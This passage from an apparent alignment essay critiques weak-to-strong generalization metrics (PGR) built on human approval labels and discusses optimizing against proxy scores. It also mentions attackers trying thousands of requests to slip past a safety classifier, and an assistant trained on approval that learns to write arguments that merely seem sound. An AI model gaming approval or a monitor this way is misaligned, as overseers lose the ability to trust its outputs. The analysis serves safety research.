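Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 answers to difficult medical questions, and its labels record whether people approved of each answer. For 100 of the answers, people approved of bad advice or rejected good advice. The weak supervisor agrees with 70% of the labels and the strong ceiling with 95%. A student that predicts approval very well also agrees with 95%, so its PGR is 1.

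A second student judges the quality of the advice correctly every time. It agrees with the labels on only the 900 answers where approval and quality match, so its PGR is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.70}{0.95 - 0.70} = 0.8$$

Researchers who chose between methods by PGR would reject the one that gave the right answer to every question. Improving the student, enlarging the test set or repeating the experiment with other models wouldn't help, because they would all use the same kind of label. The researchers would need labels from people who knew something the original labellers didn't, such as what happened to the patients who followed the advice.

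This concern matters less for chess puzzles, whose solutions don't depend on anyone's approval. It applies directly to reward modelling and to the moral datasets used to train probes. The experiments on over-optimization have a similar limitation, because their gold score comes from another model. If both reward models share a mistake, exploiting it won't lower the gold score.

### When a rough concept is good enough

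A model may not need to share every human concept exactly. Burns and colleagues hope to elicit knowledge reliably for "some key tasks", such as superhuman reward models or safety classifiers, which people could then use to align other models. A research assistant could be useful without any view on ghosts or the comedian's joke, and people could tell it to refer unsettled questions back to them.

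This works best if people use the concept to screen outputs they would have considered anyway. In the invented example, the company has a 0.1% risk of trusting a mistaken top score if it generates one program and uses the score only as a warning, but a 91% risk if it generates 10,000 programs and picks the one with the highest score. Training a model to maximize the score is more like picking from 10,000 programs. A safety classifier can face the same problem even if its developers never optimize against it, because attackers can try thousands of requests until one gets through.

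The reply is also stronger where there is an independent check. Suppose the company runs a test that catches 99% of the programs with mistaken top scores and passes all the deserving ones. That leaves 10 bad programs and 100 good ones from the original 1,100, so the share of bad programs falls from 91% to 9%. But if the check is a human reviewer who finds the same programs convincing for the same reasons, all 1,100 pass and the share stays at 91%.

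Some alignment research can be checked directly, as when software verifies a formal proof or other researchers rerun an experiment. But an AI assistant may also have to judge whether a training method will remain safe for a much more capable model, and people may have no way to test that in advance. They would have to rely on whether the assistant's argument seemed sound, and an assistant trained on their approval would have learned to write arguments that seem sound.

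The acceptable error rate also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A research team can accept a 9% error rate if a bad result wastes a week of work before someone notices. It could not accept that rate for decisions about how to train the assistant's successor, because the new model might learn a mistaken concept before anyone found the error.
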